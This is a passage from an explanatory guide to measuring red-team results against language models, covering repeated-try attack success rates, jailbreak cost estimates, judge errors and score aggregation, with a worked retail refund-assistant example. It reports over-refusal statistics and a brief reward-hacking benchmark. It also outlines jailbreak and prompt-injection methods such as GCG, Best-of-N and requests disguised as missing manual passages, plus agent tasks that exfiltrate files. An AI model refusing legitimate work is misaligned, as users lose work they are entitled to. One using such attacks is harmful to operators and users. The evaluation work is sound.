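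The newer Claude Opus 5 is much harder to break but shows the same pattern. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives Anthropic's published figures for 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The success rate was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, where the formula predicts about 3%. Relying on the 0.2% figure alone would underestimate a persistent attacker's success rate tenfold, while using the formula would overestimate it by about half.

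### One sample against the best of 392

Researchers make this kind of mistake too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study by Huang and colleagues that compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2 13B Chat, a model Meta released in 2023. The new method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The older method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the request. The study reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that the new method was more effective.

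The GCG test ran the search for 500 steps, added the final string to the request and took one response. The test of the paper's own method took eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The 0.89 is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded, while the 0.31 is the share for which a single response did. An attack with only a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time.

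This doesn't prove that GCG is the better method. A fairer comparison would have given GCG 392 tries too, for example by testing the strings from 392 of its 500 steps.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the settings themselves made a difference. They collected 49 responses to each of the same 100 harmful requests under each of the 49 settings. The one-try ASR stayed near 0.2 for almost all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the wording is). But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, while more of them moved from practically no chance to a small one. The average hardly changed, but over 49 tries, many requests with a small chance of success succeeded at least once.

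An operator can run into the same problem when changing a model's settings. A regression test that tries each goal once could show no difference between two temperatures, even though an attacker who tries each goal 50 times would achieve far more of them at the higher temperature.

The researchers also sent the 160 prompts from the evaluation by Chu and colleagues to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 sophisticated jailbreaks in that evaluation reached 88% on this model with about as many tries, and most were below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Some of the prompts were also harmless questions that a model should answer, and the model is several generations old. Even so, anyone who offers a clever attack or a strong attacker should show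 that it works better than repeating the same request 50 times.

### What counts as one attempt

Two teams can use the same *k* and still count attempts differently. In one set of figures from its public competitions, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts every message from a participant as an attempt, and 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, or 2.8%. But 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, broke a model at least once. That share is closer than the per-message rate to the chance that a given person will eventually get through.

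Successes are particularly hard to count in long conversations. Cisco, the network equipment company, attacked 15 models with single prompts and also with conversations in which the attacker could rephrase or escalate after a refusal. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the ASR rose from 2.7% with single prompts to 24.7% with conversations for GPT-5.4, and from 18.1% to 73.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell from 64.9% to 30.9% for Amazon's Nova Micro. Repeating the same attack can't reduce the chance of at least one success, so the two tests must have differed in more than the number of tries. The models' ranking also differed between the tests, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

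Five messages in a conversation are therefore not five independent tries, so putting *k* = 5 into the formula won't predict the conversation's result. The retailer's team should count a whole conversation as one attempt and state how many messages the attacker could send.

A single announcement can report success in different units. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes OpenAI's July 2026 report that GPT-Red, its attacking model, succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1 but in only 0.05% of attempts against the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts scenarios in which GPT-Red could keep trying and the second counts single attempts. The first figure also covers instructions hidden in outside content, while the second covers direct prompt injections. GPT-5.6 Sol is probably far more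 resistant, since OpenAI also measured a drop from over 95% to under 10% for one particular trick, but we can't calculate how much more resistant it is from the 84% and 0.05% figures.

Some suppliers report only the number of successful attacks they found, not a rate. This number grows every time an attacking program rewords a working attack. In an experiment described in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm ran two attack programs against the same small model on 560 tasks. One program found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with new methods. In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11. The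 researchers suspect that the larger collection consisted mostly of rewordings of a few tricks. Forty tasks are a small sample, but the same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups.

### Measuring the cost of an attack

A success rate measures how often attackers got through, but not how much work they did. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, instead estimates the cost of finding an attack that works reliably. Its leaderboard covers help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

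Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves, for instance by presenting it as a missing passage in an invented technical manual. The others strengthen the attack, disguise the text or add a follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer assembled by hand.

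Running all 1,500 combinations against all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested them in three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests in each of the five areas. If it succeeded on at least half of the eight in an area, they tried it on 24 new requests in that area, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on the area's full set of 72. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set.

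| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The cost estimate depends on how rare working attacks are. If 63 in 1,000 combinations work, an attacker trying them at random can expect to test about 16 to find one. If 18 in 1,000 work, it takes about 56. The two models with no successes gave no data from which to calculate a cost directly, so the $14,200 is a statistical lower limit on what such a search would probably cost, if a universal jailbreak exists at all.

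A skilled attacker should need far fewer tests. Of the expert's 500 combinations, 77% worked on Grok 4.5, so the first or second would probably have been enough. The $58 is therefore the price for someone who has FAR.AI's tools but doesn't know which techniques work. Most attackers don't have those tools, and Timm and colleagues say that for these attackers the figures show relative difficulty, not an absolute price.

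The 75% requirement also excludes an attack that works on 70% of requests about explosives, or one that gets a single dangerous answer, so "no universal jailbreak" is a weaker claim than "no successful attack". The researchers sent messages to a chat interface, gave the models no tools, and left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. They didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Their automated judge missed 24% of the real successes in a human-labelled sample, so the true number of universal jailbreaks may be higher.

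FAR.AI published a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" with the leaderboard. To meet version 1.0, a model's safeguards must keep any known or easily discovered example of these jailbreaks from reliably getting it to help with the listed weapons or with cyberattacks. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health." A buyer can reasonably reject a model that fails the standard, because it is open to attacks that other developers already defend against. Passing isn't enough to approve a model, since attacks outside the standard may still work.

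The retailer can't use these prices, because none of FAR.AI's tests involves refunds. But estimating the cost of an attack is useful for fraud, because people who commit fraud care about profit. If each try costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker will spend *c* ÷ *p* on average to succeed once. At ten cents a try and a 1% chance of success, that is $10, so an attack that yields one $40 refund is profitable. An attack that works on every customer account is worth far more. Raising the expected cost to $5,000 would stop most people who want a $40 refund, though perhaps not someone who wants the customer database.

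### A fixed attack budget

Estimating a cost requires many attempts and several assumptions. It is simpler to give every model the same number of attacks and report how often at least one succeeds. Gray Swan does this for prompt injection in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which it launched in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks.

iAfrica, drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, gives some of the first results. Within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time. At the other end was Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 94.3%. With a gap this wide, a buyer doesn't need to worry much about the exact budget. The difference between Argon and Carbon is too small to base a purchase on.

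Nvidia also worked with Gray Swan on 12 of the tracker's benchmarks. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps editorial control and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. The poor result for Nvidia's model is consistent with these claims.

A limit of 15 attacks doesn't describe how good the attacks are. The strongest attacking program that Kurakin and colleagues used broke Argon in 34% of scenarios, with up to 320 tries. The attacks and scenarios also differ, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 2.3% and 34% comes from the number of tries. Both figures are valid, but the higher one is more relevant to an operator whose attackers can automate their work.

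Gray Swan's tracker states its units, which vary from one benchmark to the next. For chemical and biological misuse, it shows the chance that a single attempt breaks the model, for example 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. For reward hacking, where an agent cheats on an ordinary task, it shows the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Copying these numbers into the same column as the prompt injection results would mix one-try and 15-try rates.

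The retailer could base the number of tries per goal on what would stop an attacker. If the website blocks an account after ten odd requests about refunds, and opening a new account takes some effort, ten tries per goal is a sensible minimum. If nothing limits the number of requests, the team should make as many tries as it can.

Another approach is to report how much attacks reduce safety. In version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, the consortium MLCommons first measures safety without attacks, then applies well-known jailbreaks and calls the difference the "Resilience Gap". This separates the effect of the jailbreaks from ordinary misbehaviour, but the gap alone can make a worse system look better. If one assistant drops from 99% safe responses to 94% under attack and another from 70% to 68%, the second has the smaller gap but is less safe both with and without attacks. Readers therefore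 need both original scores.

### Weighting by severity

All the rates so far give every successful attack the same weight, regardless of the harm it would do. CAISI's average of 57% covers five tasks of differing severity. In one, the agent sends a harmless email to a stranger. In another, it downloads and runs a malicious program. In a third, it emails the user's five largest files to a stranger, deletes the originals and sends a ransom demand. CAISI found that the malicious program task was both very damaging and often successful, while stealing the files succeeded less often but would still be serious enough to need a defence.

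The retailer could fix its eight broken refund goals or its eight broken off-policy goals. Either fix would leave 22 of 500 goals broken and raise the score from 94 to 95.6, although the refunds probably cost the company more.

Severity weights make the difference visible. Suppose the team gives customer-data disclosure and refunds a weight of 10, off-policy answers a weight of 2 and everything else a weight of 1. It adds up the weights of the broken goals and divides by the weights of all tested goals:

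- broken: 5×1 + 8×2 + 6×1 + 3×10 + 8×10 = 137
- tested: 250×1 + 100×2 + 80×1 + 50×10 + 20×10 = 1,230

The weighted ASR is 137 ÷ 1,230 = 11.1%, so the score drops to 88.9. Fixing the refunds would now raise it to 95.4, while fixing the off-policy answers would raise it only to 90.2.

The weights are a judgement about the business. If the team gives refunds a weight of 50, the same results score 77.5. Someone who knows how much each failure would harm the business should therefore choose the weights before seeing the results, and publish them with the score. If the company can't accept an outcome at all, the report should list that result separately, because in a weighted score enough good results elsewhere can always make up for it. Vendors also build severity into their composite scores in other ways.

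Severity can also describe a single response. FORTRESS, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, tests whether models help with weapons, terrorism, political violence and crime. Each harmful prompt has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about what the response reveals. Three language models answer each question, and the majority answer counts. If a response gets "yes" on three of six questions, its risk score is 50%. The tested model's Average Risk Score is the mean of these scores over all the harmful prompts.

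An average of graded scores captures partial help, which a judge that returns only 0 or 1 must round up or down. But the average isn't a success rate. An average of 50 out of 100 could mean that half the responses gave full help and half gave none, or that every response gave half. The first case is probably worse, because a complete set of instructions is more useful to a criminal than many incomplete ones.

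### Attack rates and over-refusal

An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Less extreme cases are common, because many changes that block attacks also block legitimate requests. Operators therefore need to see the attack success rate alongside a measure of how well the system still does its job.

FORTRESS builds this in by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject, such as a request for the history of a crime instead of a plan for repeating it. The Over-Refusal Score is the percentage of harmless prompts that a model refuses. For both scores, lower is better. These results are for older models:

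| Model | Average Risk Score | Over-Refusal Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

Scale AI ranks models by risk and puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 in joint first place. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused almost three times as many harmless prompts as o3. A company whose employees often ask about security or chemistry would probably prefer o3, and might accept the higher risk of Claude 4 Opus. DeepSeek R1 refused almost no prompts, whether harmful or harmless.

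Developers can use the same pair of numbers to check an improvement. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had better resistance and that, by the company's own measurement, over-refusal hadn't changed. That rules out the simplest explanation for the better resistance, that the model had just become more cautious.

Counting an agent's refusals isn't enough, because a defence can ruin a task without refusing anything. PromptGuard, one of the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested, discards any document it flags as suspicious, including the information the agent needed from it. In one test by the Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH researchers, PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than the researchers' own defence, so it would have ranked first on attack rate alone. But the agent using it completed only 16.19% of users' tasks while under attack, Help Net Security reports.

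The retailer should report the share of legitimate refund requests that the assistant handles correctly, on ordinary days and during attacks. If the team blocks the refund goals by making the assistant refuse all refunds, the security score rises to 95.6, but customers with legitimate requests have to phone instead.

### Which measure for which decision

| Decision | Suitable measure | What to report with it |
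|---|---|---|
| Has a change introduced a regression? | ASR over attempts, with the same attacks and the same number of attempts per goal | Number of attempts per goal, stopping rule, model settings |
| How many victims would a single mass mailing claim? | ASR over goals with one try | How many people or systems would receive the attack |
| Can the assistant issue refunds without approval? | ASR over refund goals with *k* tries | The value of *k*, what limits a real attacker to *k* tries, and whether the attacker adapts |
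| Which model should we buy? | ASR over goals within a fixed budget, with the same attacks for all candidates | Source of the attacks, over-refusal |
| Which models should we reject at once? | A minimum standard such as FAR.AI's | Areas and types of attack that the standard leaves out |
| Would an attack be profitable? | Expected cost of the first success | The attacker's assumed skill and tools, and the gain from one success |
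| How much do known jailbreaks weaken a system? | Difference between safety with and without attacks | Both original values |
| What should we fix first? | Severity-weighted ASR, with a separate line for each unacceptable outcome | The weights and who chose them |
| Should we make a filter stricter? | ASR and over-refusal, before and after the change | Share of legitimate tasks completed, with and without an attack |

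## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

All of these measures start from a judge's verdicts. False alarms make an assistant look less secure than it is, and missed successes make it look more secure. The team can estimate both kinds of error by checking some verdicts by hand, then correct the score.

### Five kinds of judge

The simplest judge searches the response for a string. Early jailbreak studies counted an attack as successful if the response didn't begin with a stock refusal phrase, according to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026). This method takes almost no compute and always classifies the same text the same way, but it also counts an attack as successful when the model refuses in unfamiliar words or rambles without answering. Searching for a sign of success can instead miss successful attacks. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, part of the documentation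 for an open-source attack scanner, describes a detector that looks for a marker a well-known jailbreak tells the model to print. The detector misses attacks in which the model obeys without printing the marker.

Moderation classifiers are models trained to estimate whether a text is harmful, which is different from whether it fulfils the attacker's request. A response can be insulting but useless to the attacker, or polite but dangerous. In the tests for *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of jailbreak conversations, the classifier LlamaGuard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. HarmBench, whose harmful requests came up earlier, also supplies a more relevant classifier, trained to judge whether a response exhibits a specified behaviour.

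A language model with a rubric can judge a whole conversation. Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks* describes a judge that reads the transcript and any tool calls, then scores the attack 0 for a refusal, 0.3 for partial success, 0.7 for substantial success and 1 for complete success. By default, a score of 0.3 or higher counts as a breach. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lowers the attack success rate without any change to the agent. Style also affects such judges' decisions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an experiment in which an apology at the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

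People can apply a company's policy to cases that nobody foresaw, but they are slow and don't always agree. For *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts independently labelled 700 responses to jailbreaks and agreed on 93.4% of them. Three language models agreed with individual experts 88.5% to 97.1% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. Disagreement on about 7% of responses is large when the attack success rate being measured is 6%.

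The fifth kind of judge checks what a tool did rather than the text. For the retailer, software can compare the payment records before and after each attempt. This check can give the wrong result if the test uses a mock refund tool that accepts calls the real one would reject, or if the software reads the records before the payment has gone through. It also can't detect harm done in words alone, such as giving out a customer's address. The retailer therefore needs payment records to judge refunds and a rubric or a person to judge off-policy answers.

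### How judge errors change the rate

Two error rates describe a judge:

- the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes;
- the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that the judge marks as successes.

FAR.AI's automated judge missed 24% of real successes, so its true positive rate, also called recall, was 76%. A detector's precision is the share of flagged responses that are real successes. Precision can't replace the false positive rate, because it also depends on how common successes are in the sample.

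The ASR that a judge reports will on average be

expected ASR = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally secure systems appear to differ. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. The TPR and FPR below follow from their published figures.

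| System | True rate | Judge's accuracy | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A buyer would choose A, although the systems differ only in how the judge misclassifies their responses. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case with real models, in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful but rarely made this error with other models. Errors can also depend on the type of attack. Attacks that append nonsense strings may produce confused responses, which common judges tend to count as successes.

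Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

The retailer's judge gave an ASR of 6% over goals. If the judge's TPR is 0.9 and its FPR is 0.03, the true rate is 0.03 ÷ 0.87, or about 3.4%, which means 17 broken goals instead of 30 and a score of 96.6. If its TPR is 0.7 and its FPR is 0, the true rate is 0.06 ÷ 0.7, or about 8.6%, which means 43 broken goals and a score of 91.4. A reader who sees only the reported score of 94 can't tell which of these is closer to the truth.

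False alarms matter most when few attacks succeed. In the first case, a false positive rate of 3% produces about 14 false alarms among the 483 unbroken goals, so almost half of the 30 goals on the developers' repair list don't need repairing.

These error rates must describe verdicts on whole goals, because the 6% is a rate over goals. If the judge's errors are independent and it wrongly flags 3% of failed attempts, then with five attempts per goal it will wrongly flag 1 − 0.97^5 = 14% of the goals for which every attempt failed. To keep the FPR over goals at 3%, it could wrongly flag only about 0.6% of failed attempts.

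### How reliable model judges are

Mu tested six judges from jailbreak research on two sets of human-labelled responses. Five of the judges used the same language model with different instructions, and the sixth was the HarmBench classifier. The best judge, JADES, splits each harmful request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the 400 responses in one set and 95.2% of the 330 in the other, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The team that designed JADES also built the first set, which could have favoured it, but the team that designed a rival judge built the second.

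At a false positive rate of 5.8%, the retailer would get 29 false alarms in 500 goals even if every attack had failed. The real number would probably be lower, because ordinary refusals are easier to recognise than many of the responses in Mu's sets.

High accuracy can also make a judge look better than it is. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was right about 85.5% of the second set. But only 73 of those 330 attacks had succeeded, so a judge that called every attack a failure would have been right 78% of the time. Mu's percentages imply that the JailbreakBench judge marked 85 responses as successes, of which 55 were real, and missed 18 others. These errors largely cancelled out in its ASR, which would have been 26% against a true rate of 22%, but more than a third of the attacks it counted as successes had failed.

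Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, ran garak against three models and collected about 23,000 responses. They judged the same responses twice, once with garak's default judges, most of which follow fixed rules, and once with a judge built on Grok 4.1. The verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and in six categories they differed on more than half.

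Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a reference to find out which judge was right in those 22 categories. The Grok judge agreed with it 89% of the time and the default judges 72%. For malware requests, the figures were 95% and 21%. But the default judges did better in four categories, so replacing them all wasn't the best choice. A majority vote of three language models did slightly worse than Grok alone. Using Grok throughout added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15, so cost is a poor reason to keep an unreliable string match.

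The 89% figure measures agreement between two language models, which may make the same mistakes. Erez and colleagues also checked the reference against one human, the paper's first author, on 200 responses, and the two agreed on 93% of them. Ten of the reference's 14 errors were false alarms.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much lower accuracy for judges. The researchers collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four well-known judges were right only slightly more than half the time. The HarmBench classifier, which agreed with people on 88.3% of Mu's first set, scored as low as 45% on one model's responses to undisguised requests.

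Much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the responses. They labelled only those that another judge had already marked as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that judges get right. The coin-flip result therefore describes how well judges re-examine suspicious responses, not their accuracy over a whole test. (The paper also contradicts itself on how many of these responses were really harmful. It gives 1,437 of 6,642, which is 22%, but prints 78% beside that count.)

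A judge's false alarms matter in tests with many tries. An attack called Best-of-N generates up to 10,000 responses to variations of a request and succeeds if the judge flags any of them, so a single false alarm can count as a success. In one comparison, it had the highest attack success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Adding more judges wouldn't reliably have solved this, because on some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels.

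### Checking verdicts by hand

The retailer can't use the error rates from these studies, because its judge evaluates different responses. It also shouldn't assume that one model's error rates apply to another, and the reporting checklist in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) requires a justification for doing so. When two systems have similar scores, even a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

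The team should follow this procedure separately for each system and each type of attack:

1. Write down what counts as success.
2. Draw a random sample of goals that the judge marked as broken, and another of goals that it marked as unbroken. If there are few broken goals, take them all.
3. Have people label the attempts at these goals without seeing the judge's verdicts.
4. Calculate the share of goals in each sample that really broke.
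5. Multiply each share by the proportion of all goals that received that verdict, and add the two results.
6. Report the corrected rate with an interval that includes the uncertainty from the hand-labelled samples.

Suppose the team checks all 30 goals that the judge marked as broken and finds that 16 really broke. It also checks 100 of the other 470 and finds one that the judge missed. Pooling all types of attack for brevity, the corrected rate is

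0.06 × 16/30 + 0.94 × 1/100 = 4.1%

The score becomes 95.9. But one miss in a sample of 100 is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 5%, so the true attack success rate for these 500 goals could be from 3.4% to about 8.3%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from attacks that the judge marked as failures, which reviewers have the least reason to read. The refund goals don't need a sample, because the payment records show whether each of the 100 attempts succeeded.

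The shares from this test may not apply to the next one. If developers fix the refund problem, real successes will fall but perhaps false alarms won't, so less than 16/30 of the flagged goals will be real. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a correction based on TPR and FPR still works when the true success rate changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Estimating these error rates requires enough examples of both real successes and real failures.

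Lee and colleagues also give a formula for an interval that combines uncertainty from the test and from the hand labels. Suppose the retailer has labels for 20 real successes, of which its judge caught 18, and for 200 real failures, of which the judge wrongly flagged six as successes. The observed 6% then becomes about 3.4% after correction, with a 95% interval from 0% to 7.4%. Without the correction, the interval around the 6% would run from about 4% to 8%. The correction removes a bias, but the interval is wider because 220 labels are too few to estimate a rate this low precisely.

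### Changes to the score without a new attack

Some routine operations can still change the score after the verdicts are in. The first is the handling of tests that end in errors. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* explains that its ASR covers only attacks that got a valid response. Suppose the retailer's refund server was down during the test and all 20 refund goals ended in errors. Leaving them out gives 22 broken goals out of 480 and a score of 95.4, so the server failure has raised the score. Counting them as passes gives 95.6. Strands Agents leaves errors out of its ASR, but its "passed" field is always true for an attack that ended in an error, so a customer's script that counts this field would count errors as passes.

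An error may also be a result of the attack. If a malicious prompt crashes the assistant, the team has found a weakness. If a filter blocks a prompt and returns an error code, the defence worked, and leaving the case out makes the system look worse than it is. If the team doesn't know what caused the errors, it can calculate the score twice, counting them first as successful attacks and then as failed ones. With 20 errors and 22 known successful attacks, the score lies between 91.6 and 95.6.

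The second operation is overriding a verdict. Like Dreadnode, Palo Alto Networks lets customers correct a verdict and then recalculate the scores, including the vendor's own risk score. It keeps the original verdict, and the exported report shows both verdicts, who made the change and when. Correcting errors is legitimate, but correcting only one kind biases the score. If the retailer's reviewers clear only the 14 false alarms, 16 of 500 goals remain broken and the score rises to 96.8. The sample of unbroken goals also revealed a missed success, and accounting for both kinds of error suggested a score of 95.9.

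The third is suppressing a finding. In Mend's software, a user who suppresses a failed test must give a reason, according to *Red Teaming Dashboards*. The finding then disappears from the statistics and summary reports, and the ASR in the compliance section changes. If the retailer suppressed its eight refund findings because managers had accepted the risk, the score would rise to about 95.5. But the attacks would still work, so they belong in the rate. Mend's compliance settings can also hide failures, because the customer sets a minimum severity and every failure below it counts as passed.

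| Operation | When it is legitimate | What must stay on record |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out errors | The cause had nothing to do with the attack, and repeating the test didn't help | Number and causes of errors for each type of attack, and the score with errors counted as successes |
| Overriding a verdict | The verdict contradicts the written criteria, and reviewers also check a sample of judged failures | Transcript, both verdicts, reviewer, date, reason, and the score before and after |
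| Suppressing a finding | The test was faulty, a duplicate or outside the agreed scope | The finding, the reason, who approved it, and the score with the finding included |
| Counting low-severity failures as passed | The team chose the cut-off before seeing the results | The cut-off and the number of failures below it |

Palo Alto Networks also uses corrections as feedback for the judge in future scans of the same system, so a better score next month may partly reflect a more lenient judge. If the retailer has kept its old transcripts, it can check this by running the new judge on them and comparing the verdicts with the original ones.

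## Combining many results into one score

Even if the retailer accepts its judge's verdicts, the team still has to combine 500 of them into one number, and its choice of rule can change the score more than any repair to the assistant. The tile's 94 comes from pooling all the goals, while another common rule gives 60.

### Four rules for the same verdicts

The assistant passes 98% of the goals for harmful content, 94% for customer-data disclosure, 92.5% for system-prompt disclosure, 92% for off-policy answers and 60% for refunds. The table combines these results in four ways. Its last two columns show what each score would be if developers fixed all eight broken refund goals, or all eight broken off-policy goals.

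| Rule | Calculation | Score now | Refunds fixed | Off-policy answers fixed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pooled pass rate | Unbroken goals ÷ all goals | 94.0 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| Mean of categories | Sum of the five pass rates ÷ 5 | 87.3 | 95.3 | 88.9 |
| Harmonic mean of categories | 5 ÷ sum of (1 ÷ pass rate) | 84.5 | 95.2 | 85.7 |
| Worst category | Lowest of the five pass rates | 60.0 | 92.0 | 60.0 |

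Pooling gives every goal the same weight, so the weight of a category is its share of the goals:

0.50 × 98 + 0.20 × 92 + 0.16 × 92.5 + 0.10 × 94 + 0.04 × 60 = 94

In the pooled score, harmful content gets half the weight and refunds get 4%. These weights come from the number of goals of each kind in the test, not from a decision by the retailer about what matters. The test contains far more harmful requests because they are easy to download, while somebody has to write refund goals for this particular assistant. If the team downloaded another 500 harmful requests and the assistant resisted 98% of them, the pooled score would rise to 96 and the other three scores wouldn't change. Pooling makes sense if real attackers try the goals in roughly the tested proportions and every success does about the same harm.

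The number of judges can also distort a pooled rate. garak's *Reporting* describes a results table that pools counts across detectors, garak's term for judges, so an attempt that three detectors examine counts three times.

A team that averages the five category scores treats the categories as equally important, so a point gained on system-prompt disclosure makes up for a point lost on refunds. The mean also depends on how the team divides the goals into categories. If it split harmful content into hate, violence, self-harm, sexual content and weapons, each with a pass rate of 98%, there would be nine categories and the mean would rise from 87.3 to 92.1, even though the team had run no new attacks.

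The harmonic mean gives more influence to low pass rates, because 1 ÷ pass rate grows faster as the rate falls. If the retailer's pass rate on refunds dropped from 60% to 50%, its harmonic mean would fall by 4.5 points. A drop from 98% to 88% on harmful content would lower it by only 1.6 points. The ordinary mean would fall by 2 points in both cases. Using the harmonic mean reflects a judgement that strength in one area only partly makes up for weakness in another, and less so as the weakness gets worse.

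HiveTrace, which runs a leaderboard of filters that classify requests as harmful or safe, uses the harmonic mean to combine scores on related datasets, so that high scores on easy datasets don't obscure a low one. Its claim that the weakest dataset "defines the group score" is too strong. The retailer's harmonic mean is 84.5, which is much closer to the scores for its four good categories than to the 60% for refunds. To combine the groups, HiveTrace uses the geometric mean, which multiplies *M* scores and takes the *M*th root. A low score reduces the geometric mean more than the ordinary mean but less than the harmonic mean. The retailer's geometric mean would be 86.0.

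If the overall score is the worst category's score, strong results elsewhere can't make up for a weakness. This rule fits the threat from an attacker who needs only one way in and will look for the easiest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives similar reasoning for FAR.AI's ranking of models by the cost of finding one reliable jailbreak. But the score doesn't reflect progress outside the worst category, so the retailer's developers could fix every off-policy answer and still see 60. It also doesn't account for what that category covers. An assistant that revealed its system prompt on 40% of goals but never issued a wrong refund could score 60 as well. The retailer's 60 is based on 20 goals, so a single goal changes it by five points.

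None of these rules accounts for severity. A team could combine any of the means above with severity weights, such as the 1, 2 and 10 that gave 88.9 in the earlier example.

### garak's Tier-Biased Score Aggregate

Few suppliers publish enough for a customer to recalculate a score by hand, but NVIDIA does for garak. *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* sets out the formula for garak's Tier-Biased Score Aggregate (TBSA), which ranges from 1.0 to 5.0, with higher scores being better.

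A garak scan consists of probes, each of which is a set of attacks of one kind. Every pairing of a probe with a detector has its own pass rate. garak also sorts probes into tiers, and failures in tier 1 count most. The calculation then has six steps:

1. Grade each pair's pass rate from 1 (awful) to 5 (great), and separately grade how it compares with other models' pass rates.
2. Keep the lower of the two grades.
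3. Put the grades for tier 1 in one list and those for tier 2 in another, and leave out all lower tiers.
4. Take the harmonic mean of each list.
5. Average the two means, counting tier 1 twice.
6. Round to one decimal place.

Suppose a system's tier 1 grades are 5, 5, 4 and 1, and its tier 2 grades are 4, 4 and 5.

- Tier 1: 4 ÷ (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/1) = 4 ÷ 1.65 = 2.42
- Tier 2: 3 ÷ (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 3 ÷ 0.70 = 4.29
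- TBSA: (2 × 2.42 + 4.29) ÷ 3 = 3.04, which rounds to 3.0

With ordinary means in step 4, the score would have been 3.9. If the grade of 1 had been a 5, the TBSA would have been 4.6, so one serious failure lowers this system's score by 1.6 points.

The penalty shrinks as a scan grows. If tier 1 contained 16 more pairs, all with a grade of 5, the same failure would give the system a score of 4.2. A reader also can't recover the grades from the score. A system with a 3 on every probe would also get 3.0, even though it is mediocre throughout and the system in the example has a single weakness that someone could start fixing right away.

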